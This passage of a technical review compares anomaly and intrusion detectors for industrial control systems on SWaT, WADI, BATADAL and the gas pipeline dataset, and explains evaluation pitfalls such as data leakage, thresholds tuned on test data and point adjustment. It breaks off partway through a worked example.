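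The researchers tested whether the alarms were understandable by interviewing six practitioners about three attacks and one false alarm on the SWaT tank. Participants misread only one of the 18 attack cases. They had more trouble with the false alarm, which three of the six identified correctly, while two others said they could not find an attack. The results are encouraging, but the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and chose a tank that is quick to understand.

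### From residuals to one alarm

In the SWaT attack described earlier, the controller received a constant level reading of 700 mm while water entered the tank and none left. Suppose the inflow meter reads 2.5. GeCo's equation predicts a rise of 0.192 × 2.5 + 0.009 = 0.489 mm each second, but the reported level doesn't move, so the residual is 0.489 mm. A single residual of that size could be noise, but noise is much less likely to produce the same residual every second.

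GeCo therefore adds residuals up with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + |x_t − x̂_t| − δ)

The allowance δ is the mean training residual plus one standard deviation, so the sum C tends to fall back to zero under ordinary noise. GeCo raises an alarm when C exceeds its largest training value multiplied by a safety factor. If, for illustration, δ is 0.3 and the threshold is 10, the frozen level adds 0.189 to C each second and the alarm comes after 53 seconds.

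Kravchik and Shabtai instead divided each sensor's residual by its largest value in training and took the highest result across all sensors. They raised an alarm only if that result stayed above the threshold for a set number of samples. This suppresses alarms from brief glitches, but an attack shorter than the waiting period may never trigger one.

Taking the highest residual across sensors keeps an attack on one sensor visible. If 50 sensors have a residual of 1 and one has a residual of 10, the average is only 1.18. But taking the highest also lets one noisy sensor raise a false alarm. Boggia and colleagues compared averaging with two voting rules, one that raises an alarm when a single sensor is abnormal and one that requires at least half of them to be. The single-sensor rule worked best on datasets with short anomalies, while averaging or the half-of-sensors rule worked best on SWaT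 and WADI, where attacks last longer. The researchers chose the best rules using the attack labels, which a plant owner wouldn't have.

### BATADAL and the early surprise

*Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2017 BATADAL contest, which compared detectors from seven teams. The organisers simulated a town's water network with seven tanks, 11 pumps and nine controllers, and gave the teams hourly readings of 43 signals. The teams had a year of data without attacks and a shorter recording with seven attacks, only one of them fully labelled. They then submitted alarms for a test recording with seven more attacks.

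The contest score was the average of two parts:

S = 0.5 × S_TTD + 0.5 × S_CLF

S_TTD is 1 minus the fraction of an attack that passed before detection, averaged over all attacks. S_CLF is the average of recall and the share of normal hours without an alarm. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.25, and one that always raised an alarm would score 0.75, because the organisers considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. Scores are therefore best judged by how far they exceed 0.75.

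The leading entry scored 0.97 by reconstructing the simulation in MATLAB, which would be much harder to do for a real town. An entry that combined statistical checks, a neural network and PCA scored 0.949. Another that used a variational autoencoder, which also learns a probability distribution, scored 0.802.

Kravchik and Shabtai later ran their own models on the same test data, and on SWaT:

| Method | BATADAL contest score | SWaT F1, by sample |
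|---|---|---|
| PCA, one sample at a time | 0.898 | 0.817 |
| PCA, seven samples at a time | no improvement | 0.879 |
| Autoencoder | 0.926 | 0.844 |
| Convolutional forecaster | 0.894 | 0.871 |
| Autoencoder on frequencies | 0.969 | 0.873 |

They were surprised that PCA did so well, and suggested that many relationships in SWaT are linear. PCA models were also much smaller and faster to train. The smallest one for BATADAL took up 6 kilobytes and was fitted in 0.06 seconds. The smallest autoencoder took up 67 kilobytes and needed many passes through the data, each lasting 0.27 seconds.

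These scores are somewhat inflated. The contestants had submitted their alarms without seeing the correct labels, whereas Kravchik and Shabtai could compare many settings on the labelled test data and report the best. They also used test data to choose sensors. PCA and the neural networks both had these advantages, so the small gap between them is more trustworthy than the scores.

*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) reports that the BATADAL contest inspired many later detectors but relied entirely on simulated hydraulics. Kravchik and Shabtai found a sign of the simulation in one attack that should have left a tank overflowing. The readings returned to their usual cycle as soon as the attack ended, although a real network would have needed time to use up the excess water.

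### Simple and neural methods since 2025

*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, lists an F1 of 0.879 for PCA on SWaT and more than 0.97 for newer methods. These results come from separate papers that don't all score the same way, so the gap may have little to do with the models. PCA's own F1 on SWaT varies by more than that. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.651, and *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports about 0.35. A new model can thus appear to beat PCA easily if its developers run PCA with poorly cleaned data, a short window or a badly chosen threshold.

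The *Rethinking* paper compared detectors by AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On SWaT, it found almost no difference between PCA (0.921), an autoencoder (0.917) and a convolutional network (0.918). On WADI, the convolutional network scored slightly higher than PCA, 0.871 to 0.849, and the autoencoder scored lower, at 0.779.

F1 scores are usually lower on WADI than on SWaT. The digital-twin paper's model scored 0.615 on WADI, the highest in its comparison, while PCA scored 0.395. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports 0.583 for its model, the second highest in its comparison. But Kravchik and Shabtai had already reached 0.683 in 2019 using PCA on windows of eight samples, after removing WADI's unstable sensors. The cleaning and the choice of window probably explain much of the difference between the two PCA scores.

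Wolsing and colleagues ran GeCo and five other detectors in the same software framework. SIMPLE combines four basic checks, including one that tests whether values stay within their usual range. Seq2SeqNN forecasts with a neural network.

| Dataset | F1: GeCo | F1: SIMPLE | F1: Seq2SeqNN | Attacks caught: GeCo | Attacks caught: SIMPLE | Attacks caught: Seq2SeqNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.862 | 0.779 | 0.175 | 31 of 36 | 27 of 36 | 27 of 36 |
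| WADI | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.205 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| HAI | 0.639 | 0.547 | 0.060 | 45 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| BATADAL | 0.823 | 0.472 | 0.096 | 14 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

F1 here is calculated over individual samples. Seq2SeqNN caught as many SWaT attacks as SIMPLE but flagged only 11% of the attack samples, so its F1 is far lower. GeCo raised four false alarms on SWaT, eight on HAI and none on the other two datasets, not counting alarms within a minute of an attack.

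GeCo had some advantages in this comparison, because its developers chose its alarm settings separately for each dataset and ran rival detectors on datasets those detectors weren't designed for. But GeCo also caught all five attacks in a test on a simulated chemical plant, with default settings and no false alarms. SIMPLE came close to GeCo on two of the four datasets, even though its checks are basic. However, in *CoFacS* (2025), which simulates a complete factory, the range check missed an attack that delayed updates while keeping every value within bounds, and a timing check caught it late.

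Shi and colleagues compared GeCo with four neural detectors by applying the same Mahalanobis score to each detector's residuals. GeCo had the highest AUC on SWaT, 0.887 against 0.814 for GDN. On WADI, its AUC was 0.675, below the 0.886 of NSIBF, which combines a neural model of the process with a statistical filter. GDN's AUC on WADI was 0.450, worse than guessing, but it rose to 0.785 when the researchers continually updated the score's mean and covariance using recent residuals.

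The strongest evidence for a newer neural design comes from Boggia and colleagues. They tested an inverted transformer, which applies attention across sensors instead of time, on SWaT. It reached an MCC of 0.964, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for three other neural models. But the inverted transformer used the full dataset, while the others used only a tenth of it because they could not process the rest. The comparison also leaves out PCA.

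Blakely's test is closer to what an operator needs, because it fixes the false-positive rate at 0.1% before comparing detection rates. It covers 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility, with disturbances that stay inside the plant's observed limits. In the simulation, at the second of four severity levels, the classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven kinds of disturbance, while the neural detectors reached a detection rate of 0.89 or better for only two. Detection rates were lower on the real facility, and the neural detectors again did worst. Blakely added the disturbances to recorded data, so neither process could react to them, and the results may not carry over to attacks inside the control loop. Blakely also summarises an earlier benchmark by Hartung and colleagues, in which none of 30 methods was consistently best at detecting ordinary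 process faults.

These results give a developer little reason to start with a neural network. A carefully tuned PCA model with range and timing checks takes very little computation to train, and a more complex detector is worth using only if it outperforms this one on the plant's own data.

### Running it live

A live detector can use only past readings, so it must set its scaling, choice of sensors and threshold from earlier data. Kravchik and Shabtai got better results on SWaT when they standardised residuals with statistics from the test recording. A plant could approximate that by updating the statistics as new readings arrive, but a long attack might then come to look normal.

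The sampling interval limits how soon an attack can appear in the data. SWaT's historian stores a reading every second, while BATADAL has one reading per hour. If the developer keeps only one in five SWaT readings, the remaining data may not show a two-second pulse.

The best window length depends on the plant. Lengthening the window from one sample to seven helped Kravchik and Shabtai's PCA models on SWaT, but lengthening it from one to ten on BATADAL cut F1 from 0.875 to 0.479. The detector also cannot produce its first score until the window fills. Their convolutional model for BATADAL used 18 hourly samples, so it would need 18 hours after every restart. After that, a long window need not cause a long delay, because an attack can change the score soon after it enters the window. PhaseNet++, however, was tested on non-overlapping 60-sample windows, so at one reading a second, an attack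 that began just after a window opened would not be scored for nearly a minute. Overlapping windows would shorten the wait but require more computing.

Computing time rarely limits a detector during operation. On a large server, GeCo took between 0.1 and 1.7 milliseconds to check each set of readings. Retraining could be a bigger problem, because if someone replaced a pump at a plant the size of WADI, a full new search would take almost seven weeks. Engineers could shorten the search by considering only nearby equipment.

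Operators need the alarm to come before the damage. BATADAL's score doesn't measure this, because it divides the detection delay by the length of the attack. In one of the contest's practice attacks, the pumps ran for 60 hours and a tank overflowed. Detecting a 60-hour attack after six hours would lower the timing score for that attack by only a tenth, even if the tank had overflowed after five.

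In the SWaT example, suppose the tank has 100 mm of room left when the attack starts. At 0.489 mm a second, it overflows after about 204 seconds. The CUSUM alarm at 53 seconds leaves the operator about two and a half minutes to find and close the valve. Halving the threshold would bring the alarm forward to 27 seconds, but ordinary noise would also set it off more often.

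## Classifying network traffic and testing on unseen attacks

Network traffic contains information that process data lacks, such as which machine sent a command. Many detectors that analyze network traffic are supervised classifiers. These often score above 99% on public datasets, but they can miss nearly every packet of an attack type that was not in their training data.

### From packets to features

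A classifier needs each example as a row of numbers, called features. Each row can represent one packet. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, a message contains a device address, a function code for the requested operation (such as reading or writing a value) and the data. *Contrastive-KAN* (2025) describes a version of the gas pipeline dataset with 26 features per row, covering the network message, the controller's settings and the measured pressure. Seven of these features have the same value in every row, which leaves 19 to train on.

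The other option is to use one row per flow, which summarises a whole exchange between two machines by its duration, packet sizes and timing. Flows are compact, but building them delays detection, as Omar (2026) points out in *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks*. Omar also cites earlier work in which function code, checksum and message length were the most useful features for detecting Modbus attacks, but a typical flow summary leaves out the first two.

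Text fields also have to be converted to numbers. One-hot encoding does this by giving each possible value its own column, with a 1 in the rows where that value occurs and a 0 elsewhere.

### Fitting a forest or a network

Each decision tree in a random forest sorts rows through a series of yes-or-no tests. The training software picks the test that best separates attacks from normal rows, usually by Gini impurity:

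G = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of attacks in a group. If 22 of 100 packets are attacks, G is 0.343. Suppose ten of the 22 use a function code that never occurs in normal traffic. Splitting off those ten creates a group with G = 0 and leaves 90 packets, 12 of them attacks, with G = 0.231. The weighted average is 0.208, so this split removes about 40% of the impurity. The software then repeats the search inside each group. Each tree gets a random sample of rows and considers a random subset of features at each split, so the trees make different mistakes, and the forest combines their votes.

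A neural network outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss such as

L = −Σ wᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the network gave to the correct label of row i, and wᵢ can be larger for rare classes. With a weight of 1, a row whose correct label got 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one whose correct label got 0.1 adds 2.30.

Neither method penalises mistakes on attacks that are missing from the training data, so the label for a new attack depends on where it falls relative to the existing decision boundaries.

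### Where 99% comes from

*Machine learning approaches to cybersecurity in the industrial internet of things* (Heier, Prasad and Sayeed, 2025) reviews twelve papers. In seven of them, developers collected data, cleaned it, split it into training and test sets, trained a model and scored it. When the split is random, packets from the same attack end up in both sets, so the test mostly measures whether the model recognises attacks it was trained on.

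*A Robust Cross-Domain IDS using BiGRU-LSTM-Attention ...* (Gueriani, Kheddar and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier with 978,470 parameters that sorts Edge-IIoTset traffic into normal traffic and five groups of attacks. Trained on 80% of the rows and tested on the other 20%, it reached 99.34% accuracy and took 0.1 milliseconds per row.

Some of that accuracy may come from identifying which recording a packet came from rather than recognising attacks. The time stamp and source address, which can reveal the recording, had moderate influence on the model. The researchers also seem to have added synthetic samples before splitting the data. They tested on 59,276 rows, but a fifth of the original 157,800 would be 31,560. The larger number is a fifth of the dataset after all six classes are enlarged to match the largest, which would make nearly half of the test rows synthetic. This probably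 made little difference to the headline accuracy, which was already 99.04% before balancing.

*Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) describes a more serious flaw in Edge-IIoTset. The dataset's creators processed the normal and attack recordings separately. Where a packet lacked a certain field, one process wrote "0" and the other wrote "0.0". Users who follow the dataset's instructions one-hot encode seven text columns, and in four of them the two spellings become separate features that reveal the label. A decision tree given just one of those four columns classified every test row correctly. After the full recommended preprocessing, five of six standard classifiers scored exactly 100% in all 15 rounds of testing.

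After Galal corrected the spelling and made related repairs, the best classifier's macro F1 was 0.950, and the weakest classifier's fell to 0.700. Gueriani and colleagues replaced text with numeric codes, which preserves the leak unless the software had already read both spellings as the same number, so it is unclear how much their model benefited from the leak.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, avoided those columns. They trained four small models on 16 features describing port ranges, protocol and connection flags, using 70% of the rows for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. All four reached an F1 of about 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset. The models were 4.7 to 7.9 kilobytes in size and took 0.11 to 0.40 milliseconds per prediction. But they relied mostly on port ranges, and their scores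 fell sharply on two other networks.

### Speed on small devices

Prediction times on edge hardware vary widely. *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports tests of classifiers for the Edge-IIoTset dataset on a Raspberry Pi 3 B+, a cheap single-board computer. LightGBM, a tree-based model, reached 95.25% accuracy, took up 75 kilobytes of storage and took 27 milliseconds per prediction. A convolutional neural network was slightly more accurate, at 96.73%, but took 300 milliseconds. On the newer Raspberry Pi 4, a compressed neural network in *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026) took 0.70 milliseconds and was 98.43% accurate on a different dataset.

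The model's running time can be a small part of the delay before an alarm. In *A-THENA* (2026), a random forest took 25 milliseconds to classify a sample, but the whole process took 689 milliseconds. A buyer should therefore ask for the time from a packet's arrival to the alarm. The process also needed 20.3 megabytes of memory, although the model file was under one megabyte.

### The gas pipeline test

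A 2013 review, *Machine Learning Techniques for Intrusion Detection*, reported that supervised detectors caught far fewer attacks when the test data included unseen types. There was some hope of better results on industrial traffic, which is so repetitive that a classifier might learn the normal pattern well enough to notice any departure from it.

Kus, Wolsing and colleagues tested this in *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) on three published classifiers: a random forest, a support vector machine (SVM, which separates classes with a boundary in feature space) and a bidirectional LSTM. They chose these because the code was public and other researchers had reproduced the results. They also tried to include four newer detectors, but could not get the code, and their own versions did not reproduce the published scores.

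The dataset came from the laboratory gas pipeline, where a pump and a relief valve regulate the pressure. It contains 274,628 packets. About 22% of them are attacks, which are divided into 35 types in seven categories. Kus and colleagues split the data into five parts and used each in turn for testing. For every attack type, they also moved all its packets from the training data to the test data and retrained the classifier. They then did the same for whole categories. This is now usually called leave-one-attack-out testing.

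| Withheld category | Attack types | Recall on its packets |
|---|---|---|
| Simple false sensor readings | 4 | Moderate fall for all three classifiers |
| Complex false sensor readings | 7 | Random forest 55.8%, SVM 39.6% |
| Malicious commands to change a device's state | 5 | LSTM 6.3%, down from 90.3% |
| Malicious changes to control parameters | 12 | Random forest 2.2%, down from 97.8% |
| Malicious function codes | 3 | Random forest 100%, LSTM 99.9%, SVM 54.1% |
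| Denial of service | 1 | Below 30% for the random forest and the LSTM |
| Reconnaissance | 3 | SVM 28.4%, a fall of almost 70 points |

Precision hardly changed, never falling by more than 1.6 percentage points. The classifiers missed the new attacks without raising more false alarms, so someone who watched only the alarms would not have noticed a problem.

### Inside and outside the normal range

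The results for three "random value" attacks on the pressure reading help explain the pattern. Two of them use values far outside the normal range, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while the third mostly uses values within it, such as 7.52. When Kus and colleagues withheld the third attack from training, all three classifiers missed much of it, even though they had trained on the other two.

A single decision tree shows how this can happen. Suppose normal pressures run from 5 to 10 and the only attacks in training report 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹. Standard software places each cut halfway between neighbouring training values, so it would put one at 2.5 and the other near 3.5 × 10³¹. The tree would then classify a false reading of 7.52 as normal, along with a reading of 1,000, which a simple range check would catch. It would miss both because two very loose limits were enough to separate the training attacks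 from normal traffic.

Training in the other direction worked better: a random forest trained only on the in-range attack also caught many of the out-of-range ones. Separating false readings from normal ones in the same range may have required tighter boundaries around normal traffic, and extreme values would fall outside those boundaries.

Malicious function codes were easy to detect for a different reason. These attacks use codes that never occur in the pipeline's normal traffic, but so do the reconnaissance attacks, which were still in the training data. When Kus and colleagues trained the random forest and the LSTM on only one of these two categories, the models generally caught the other. The near-perfect recall is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers can detect new kinds of attack, since a list of permitted function codes would catch the same packets.

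The false sensor readings show the same dependence. The random forest caught 55.8% of the complex false readings when it had trained on all the other categories and 55.0% when it had trained only on the simple false readings, so the remaining categories contributed almost nothing.

Parameter attacks come in similar pairs, such as two that alter the same pressure setpoint. Withholding one attack in a pair often made little difference because the other stayed in the training data. Withholding the whole category brought the random forest down to 2.2%. A test that withholds one type at a time can therefore overstate how well a model detects unseen attacks, because the dataset contains near-duplicates.

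Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers mostly learned signatures of particular attacks. The evidence from the pipeline data is strong, since three quite different models failed in similar places, but it comes from one small process.

### What later tests found

Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, used the same data to test how many attack samples a classifier needs. The random forest's recall fell from 0.987 with 48,049 attack samples in training to about 0.44 with 5,000, which is still far more than most plants could collect. Three samples were enough for an attack that used an otherwise unused function code. For one that falsified sensor readings, recall kept rising steadily as the researchers added samples, which suggests memorisation. The researchers kept the number of normal packets constant, so attacks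 also became rarer in the training data, which may explain part of the overall drop.

Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, used datasets of office-type traffic to test models on whole attack campaigns withheld from training. On one dataset, the best F1 fell from 0.997 with a random split to 0.596 with campaigns withheld. Campos then corrected the same recordings and removed unsuccessful attacks, and the best F1 with campaigns withheld was 0.949. Bad data evidently caused much of the drop, so a low score on withheld attacks does not always mean that the model cannot generalise. This test was easier than Kus and colleagues' in one respect, because the training data usually included other attacks from the same category.

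Other tests are less demanding than they seem. Gueriani and colleagues removed one attack class from training and reported up to 98.50% validation accuracy on Edge-IIoTset, but that figure covers all the traffic, not just the withheld attack. Man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker secretly relays messages between two machines, make up only 0.8% of the dataset, so a model that missed all of them could still be over 99% accurate.

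Training on more kinds of attack may help. *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025) tested transformers trained on 700 attack classes. These models can use a few labelled examples supplied at run time without retraining. The paper counted a model as failing if it scored below 80% accuracy on any attack or misclassified any normal data. Every conventional classifier failed at least once on the unseen attacks, while the best transformer never did, even without examples. Few industrial datasets contain close to 700 attack classes.

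### Training on normal traffic, and combining the two

Every attack is unseen for a detector trained only on normal traffic. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) compared five such detectors on building-automation traffic. The best was a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the normal samples. Across six attack datasets, its recall averaged 0.958 and its precision averaged 0.798. On the hardest dataset, its precision was 0.562, so about 44% of the samples it flagged were normal.

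*Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025) compared both approaches on office-type traffic. Two supervised neural networks did well on familiar attacks but lost much of their recall on new ones. A one-class SVM was more robust. Another detector, which searches for samples in sparsely populated regions, caught more unseen attacks than the supervised networks but raised more false alarms.

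Hybrid systems combine a classifier with a novelty detector. One design raises an alarm if either responds, so it catches everything that either part catches but also keeps the false alarms of both. *CITADEL* (2026) uses a hybrid to detect radio jamming in IIoT networks. It detected all known attacks and 97.1% of the activity in 15 withheld scenarios, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Detection was harder when a new jamming signal overlapped in frequency with signals from training. Attacks on controllers may be even harder to detect, because a malicious setpoint can be a value that operators use every day.

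*Prepare for Trouble and Make it Double* (2022) describes a second design, which feeds the scores of several anomaly detectors into a supervised classifier as extra features. The final decision still depends on labelled attacks, because the classifier learns from them how much weight to give each score. If the anomaly scores do little to help it classify the known attacks, it may give them little weight, so this kind of hybrid needs the same withholding test.

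### When labelled attacks are worth having

Supervised classifiers are still the better choice for attacks that a plant has good examples of. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* (2020) tested 17 algorithms on 11 datasets and found that detectors trained without labels raised more false alarms and missed more attacks than supervised ones. It recommended supervised detectors for known attacks. On the gas pipeline, the random forest flagged only about 0.2% of normal packets.

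A classifier can also identify the type of attack, which helps staff choose a response. Campos gives the examples of locking accounts after password guessing and limiting traffic during a flood. Attackers also reuse tools, such as the snap7 scripts for Siemens controllers, so a detector that recognises only familiar attacks can still be useful.

Even when a classifier has learned an attack, an intruder may escape detection by carrying it out more slowly. *Impact of Benign Connectivity Variations on Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested classifiers on encrypted industrial traffic with attacks at three intensities. Recall was high for the most intense attacks, but for three attack types it fell below 0.46 at the lowest intensity.

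Most plants can sensibly combine fixed rules for forbidden function codes and unknown addresses, a detector trained on the plant's own normal traffic, and a supervised classifier for attacks with enough recordings to train it.

### How to repeat the withholding test

The procedure below follows Kus and colleagues, with additions from the later work. It requires a dataset that labels each attack type and contains several runs of most types.

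1. **Check the features.** Remove time stamps and any addresses that only identify the recording. Then train a small decision tree on each remaining column alone, reading text as text. If one column separates attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly, find out why before going on.
2. **Split by attack run.** Divide the data into five parts, keeping all packets from one run together. Use each part once for testing. Calculate scaling and other statistics from the training rows only, as *EcoDefender* (2025) does.
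3. **Record a baseline.** Train on every attack type, and note the recall for each type and the false-positive rate on normal traffic.
4. **Withhold one type.** Remove all its packets from the training data and from any data used to choose settings or the threshold. Retrain from scratch, because a model that has already seen the attack will keep what it learned.
5. **Score the withheld type alone.** Test on normal traffic plus that attack, as *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) does. Report recall and the false-positive rate together, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall.
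6. **Withhold related types together.** Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each category, then for attacks that share a giveaway, such as an unused function code or the same altered setpoint. Categories drawn up by people do not always match the similarities that a model uses.
7. **Train on one type at a time.** Test each of these models on all the other types. High recall on another type shows which attacks resemble each other, and often explains a good result in step 4.
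8. **Run simple competitors.** Put a list of permitted function codes, a range check and a detector trained on normal traffic through the same tests.

With 35 types, seven categories and five parts, steps 4 and 6 need at least 210 training runs per classifier. That is practical for a random forest but slow for a large neural network. Tests of a large neural network could start with the categories, which need only 35 runs. The results should list every withheld type separately, because an average over 35 types could hide the 2.2%.

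## Measuring accuracy without inflating it

Withholding attack types from training shows how well a detector handles attacks it has never seen. But a score can be far too high even on familiar attacks. Four errors are common: splitting the data at random, choosing the threshold on the test data, using a scoring rule called point adjustment, and omitting a simple baseline. A reader can usually find each of them in a paper's description of its experiments.

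### Neighbouring seconds in training and test data

If developers train a model on a random 80% of the samples and test it on the rest, each test sample has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. Because neighbouring samples are nearly identical, the model can score well by memorising the neighbour. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model before the test.

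Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, measured the effect on a public dataset with normal operation and five kinds of attack. They cut the recordings into 1,529 half-second windows and tested a random forest with four ways of splitting them:

| Split | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Windows shuffled at random, five parts | 0.96 |
| Five parts made of unbroken blocks of time | 0.93 |
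| Train on everything up to a date, test on the next block, eight times | 0.88 |
| Train on the first 75% of each class, test on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Keeping neighbours together lowered the score by only 0.03. The larger drop came when the model was trained on earlier data and tested on later data, and Hoque and colleagues attribute this drop to changes in the data over time. A shortage of training data is an unlikely cause, because scores tended to fall for the later test blocks, for which the model had the most training data. The scores of four other kinds of model fell by 0.05 to 0.12. One of them, a neural network that reads five consecutive windows, had the highest score on shuffled data (0.99) but came third on time-ordered data (0.87), so leakage can also change which model looks best.

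The drop is sometimes small. On office traffic, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found that a random forest's recall on known attacks fell from 100% to 99.5% with a time-ordered split. But its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%, which would mean 60% more false alarms.

A time-ordered split can also fail completely. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026) tried one on a dataset whose creators had staged different attacks on different days, and only two of the 13 classes were left in the test data. In that case it is better to split by whole attack runs or network sessions.

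Leakage can still occur with a time-ordered split if the windows overlap. *ST-GAT* (2026) explains that two consecutive windows of length T that start s samples apart share T − s samples. With 60-sample windows that start one second apart, the last training window and the first test window share 59 samples. Scaling the data or selecting features before the split also leaks information.

The signs in a paper are phrases such as "random 80/20 split", "stratified" or "k-fold cross-validation", with no mention of time.

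### Normal and attack data from separate recordings

Hoque and colleagues also point out that each class in their dataset comes from its own recording, so a model can learn to recognise the recording instead of the attack. None of their splits removes this problem. The two most influential features in their model were the number of packets and their total length, which could simply reflect how busy the network was on the day of the recording.

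One remedy is to assign whole recordings to either training or testing, as *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) does with network captures. That requires several recordings of each class, but many industrial datasets have only one normal recording and one with attacks.

*Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) shows how to measure the problem in such a dataset, ProvICS, which comes from a testbed with real controllers and a simulated chemical reactor. One recording has 52 hours of normal operation. The other lasts 21 hours and contains 32 labelled attack actions with normal-looking periods between them. Both include activity logs from the supervisory computer and the PLC, Modbus messages, and process data.

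For each data source, they trained an isolation forest, which scores a sample by how few random cuts it takes to separate it from the rest, on the first 70% of the normal recording. They then calculated two AUCs. Both used the same trained detector and the same attack windows, but the normal windows came from a different place:

- AUC_cross compares the attack windows with the last 30% of the normal recording.
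- AUC_within compares them with the quiet periods of the attack recording, leaving out anything within five minutes of a labelled attack.

The difference, AUC_cross − AUC_within, shows how much of the apparent accuracy depends on where the normal data came from.

| Data source | Difference, 5-second windows | Difference, 60-second windows |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory computer logs | 0.44 | 0.41 |
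| PLC logs | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Modbus messages | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Process data | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Logs and messages combined | 0.54 | 0.39 |

An AUC cannot exceed 1, so a difference of 0.54 means that AUC_within was at most 0.46, no better than guessing. The best single data source also changed. Modbus messages looked best when the normal data came from the other recording, but process data was best within the attack recording, so a developer who relied on the usual comparison would have chosen the wrong source to monitor.

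Some of the difference might be legitimate, because an intruder who stays active between labelled actions would make the quiet periods look abnormal, which would lower AUC_within even for a good detector. But even before the first labelled attack, the anomaly scores from the logs and messages separated the two recordings with an AUC of at least 0.94. Widening the excluded margin from five to 15 minutes changed the differences by less than 0.01. Three supervised models showed the same pattern for the logs and messages, so it was not specific to the isolation forest.

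Ozbek and colleagues could not identify what made the recordings differ. They tried to match periods in which the reactor was in a similar state, but the matches were too poor to use. The size of the effect also depends on the dataset. It was severe on ProvICS, but in 12 comparisons on HAI the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.07, and for two of the four attack files its sign changed with the choice of normal file.

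SWaT's four attack days include long stretches of normal operation, so a tester can take both normal and attack data from the same recording. The researchers recommend that future datasets also place attacks within long periods of normal operation.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Plant operators have to choose a threshold before an attack happens. Many researchers instead try every threshold on the test data and report the highest F1. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), which uses SWaT and WADI, searches for the threshold that maximises F1. The standard training recordings for both plants contain no attacks, so such a search normally has to use the test labels.

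*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) presents tuning thresholds on the test labels as a way to keep the choice of threshold from biasing a comparison. That is reasonable if every detector is tuned the same way, but the result is the best F1 each detector could have reached on that test, so plant operators should expect a lower score.

Ozbek and colleagues set their threshold so that only 1.4% of the scores from normal training data exceeded it. In the attack recording, however, the detector that summed the scores from all four sources was in alarm for 93–95% of the time outside labelled attacks. Tuning the threshold on the attack recording would have hidden this gap.

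Developers can avoid the error by choosing the threshold on validation data kept separate from the training and test data. Bommireddy and colleagues used the 99th percentile of the validation scores. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) used the highest score on normal validation data. Shi and colleagues report recall at the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the test data, but they say openly that they set it this way.

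A score can be unrealistic even with a fixed threshold. Attacks make up 21% of Bommireddy and colleagues' test windows (546 of 2,626), compared with 12% of the samples in SWaT's attack recording. Having fewer normal windows raises precision because there are fewer chances for false alarms.

Reporting the best of several runs is the same kind of error, because it also uses the test labels to choose. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) gave meaningless scores to 250 recordings with one anomaly each, and counted how often they reached 90% of the best real detector's AUC. A single attempt reached that level on 4% of the recordings, and the best of 41 attempts reached it on 60%. When there is only one anomaly, a meaningless score that happens to be high at the right moment produces a high AUC. The area under the precision-recall curve was much harder to inflate, with the share of recordings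 rising from 2% to 8%. Lyu did not test SWaT or WADI, where the scores would have to be high by chance during many attacks.

Readers should look for "best F1", "optimal threshold" or "grid search", and for results with no number of runs.

### How point adjustment turns 0.02 into 0.96

Under point adjustment, if a detector flags any sample of an attack, the scorer counts every sample of that attack as detected. The adjustment does not change the number of false alarms.

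Suppose a recording has 100,000 samples. Attacks make up 12% of them and last 500 samples each, so there are 24 attacks. A useless detector ignores the sensors and raises an alarm on a random 1% of samples. On average it flags 120 of the 12,000 attack samples and 880 of the 88,000 normal ones. Before adjustment:

recall = 120 / 12,000 = 0.01

precision = 120 / (120 + 880) = 0.12

F1 = 2 × 0.12 × 0.01 / (0.12 + 0.01) ≈ 0.02

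The chance that the detector misses all 500 samples of an attack is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, so it hits 99.3% of attacks at least once. The scorer then credits it with about 0.9934 × 12,000 ≈ 11,921 attack samples:

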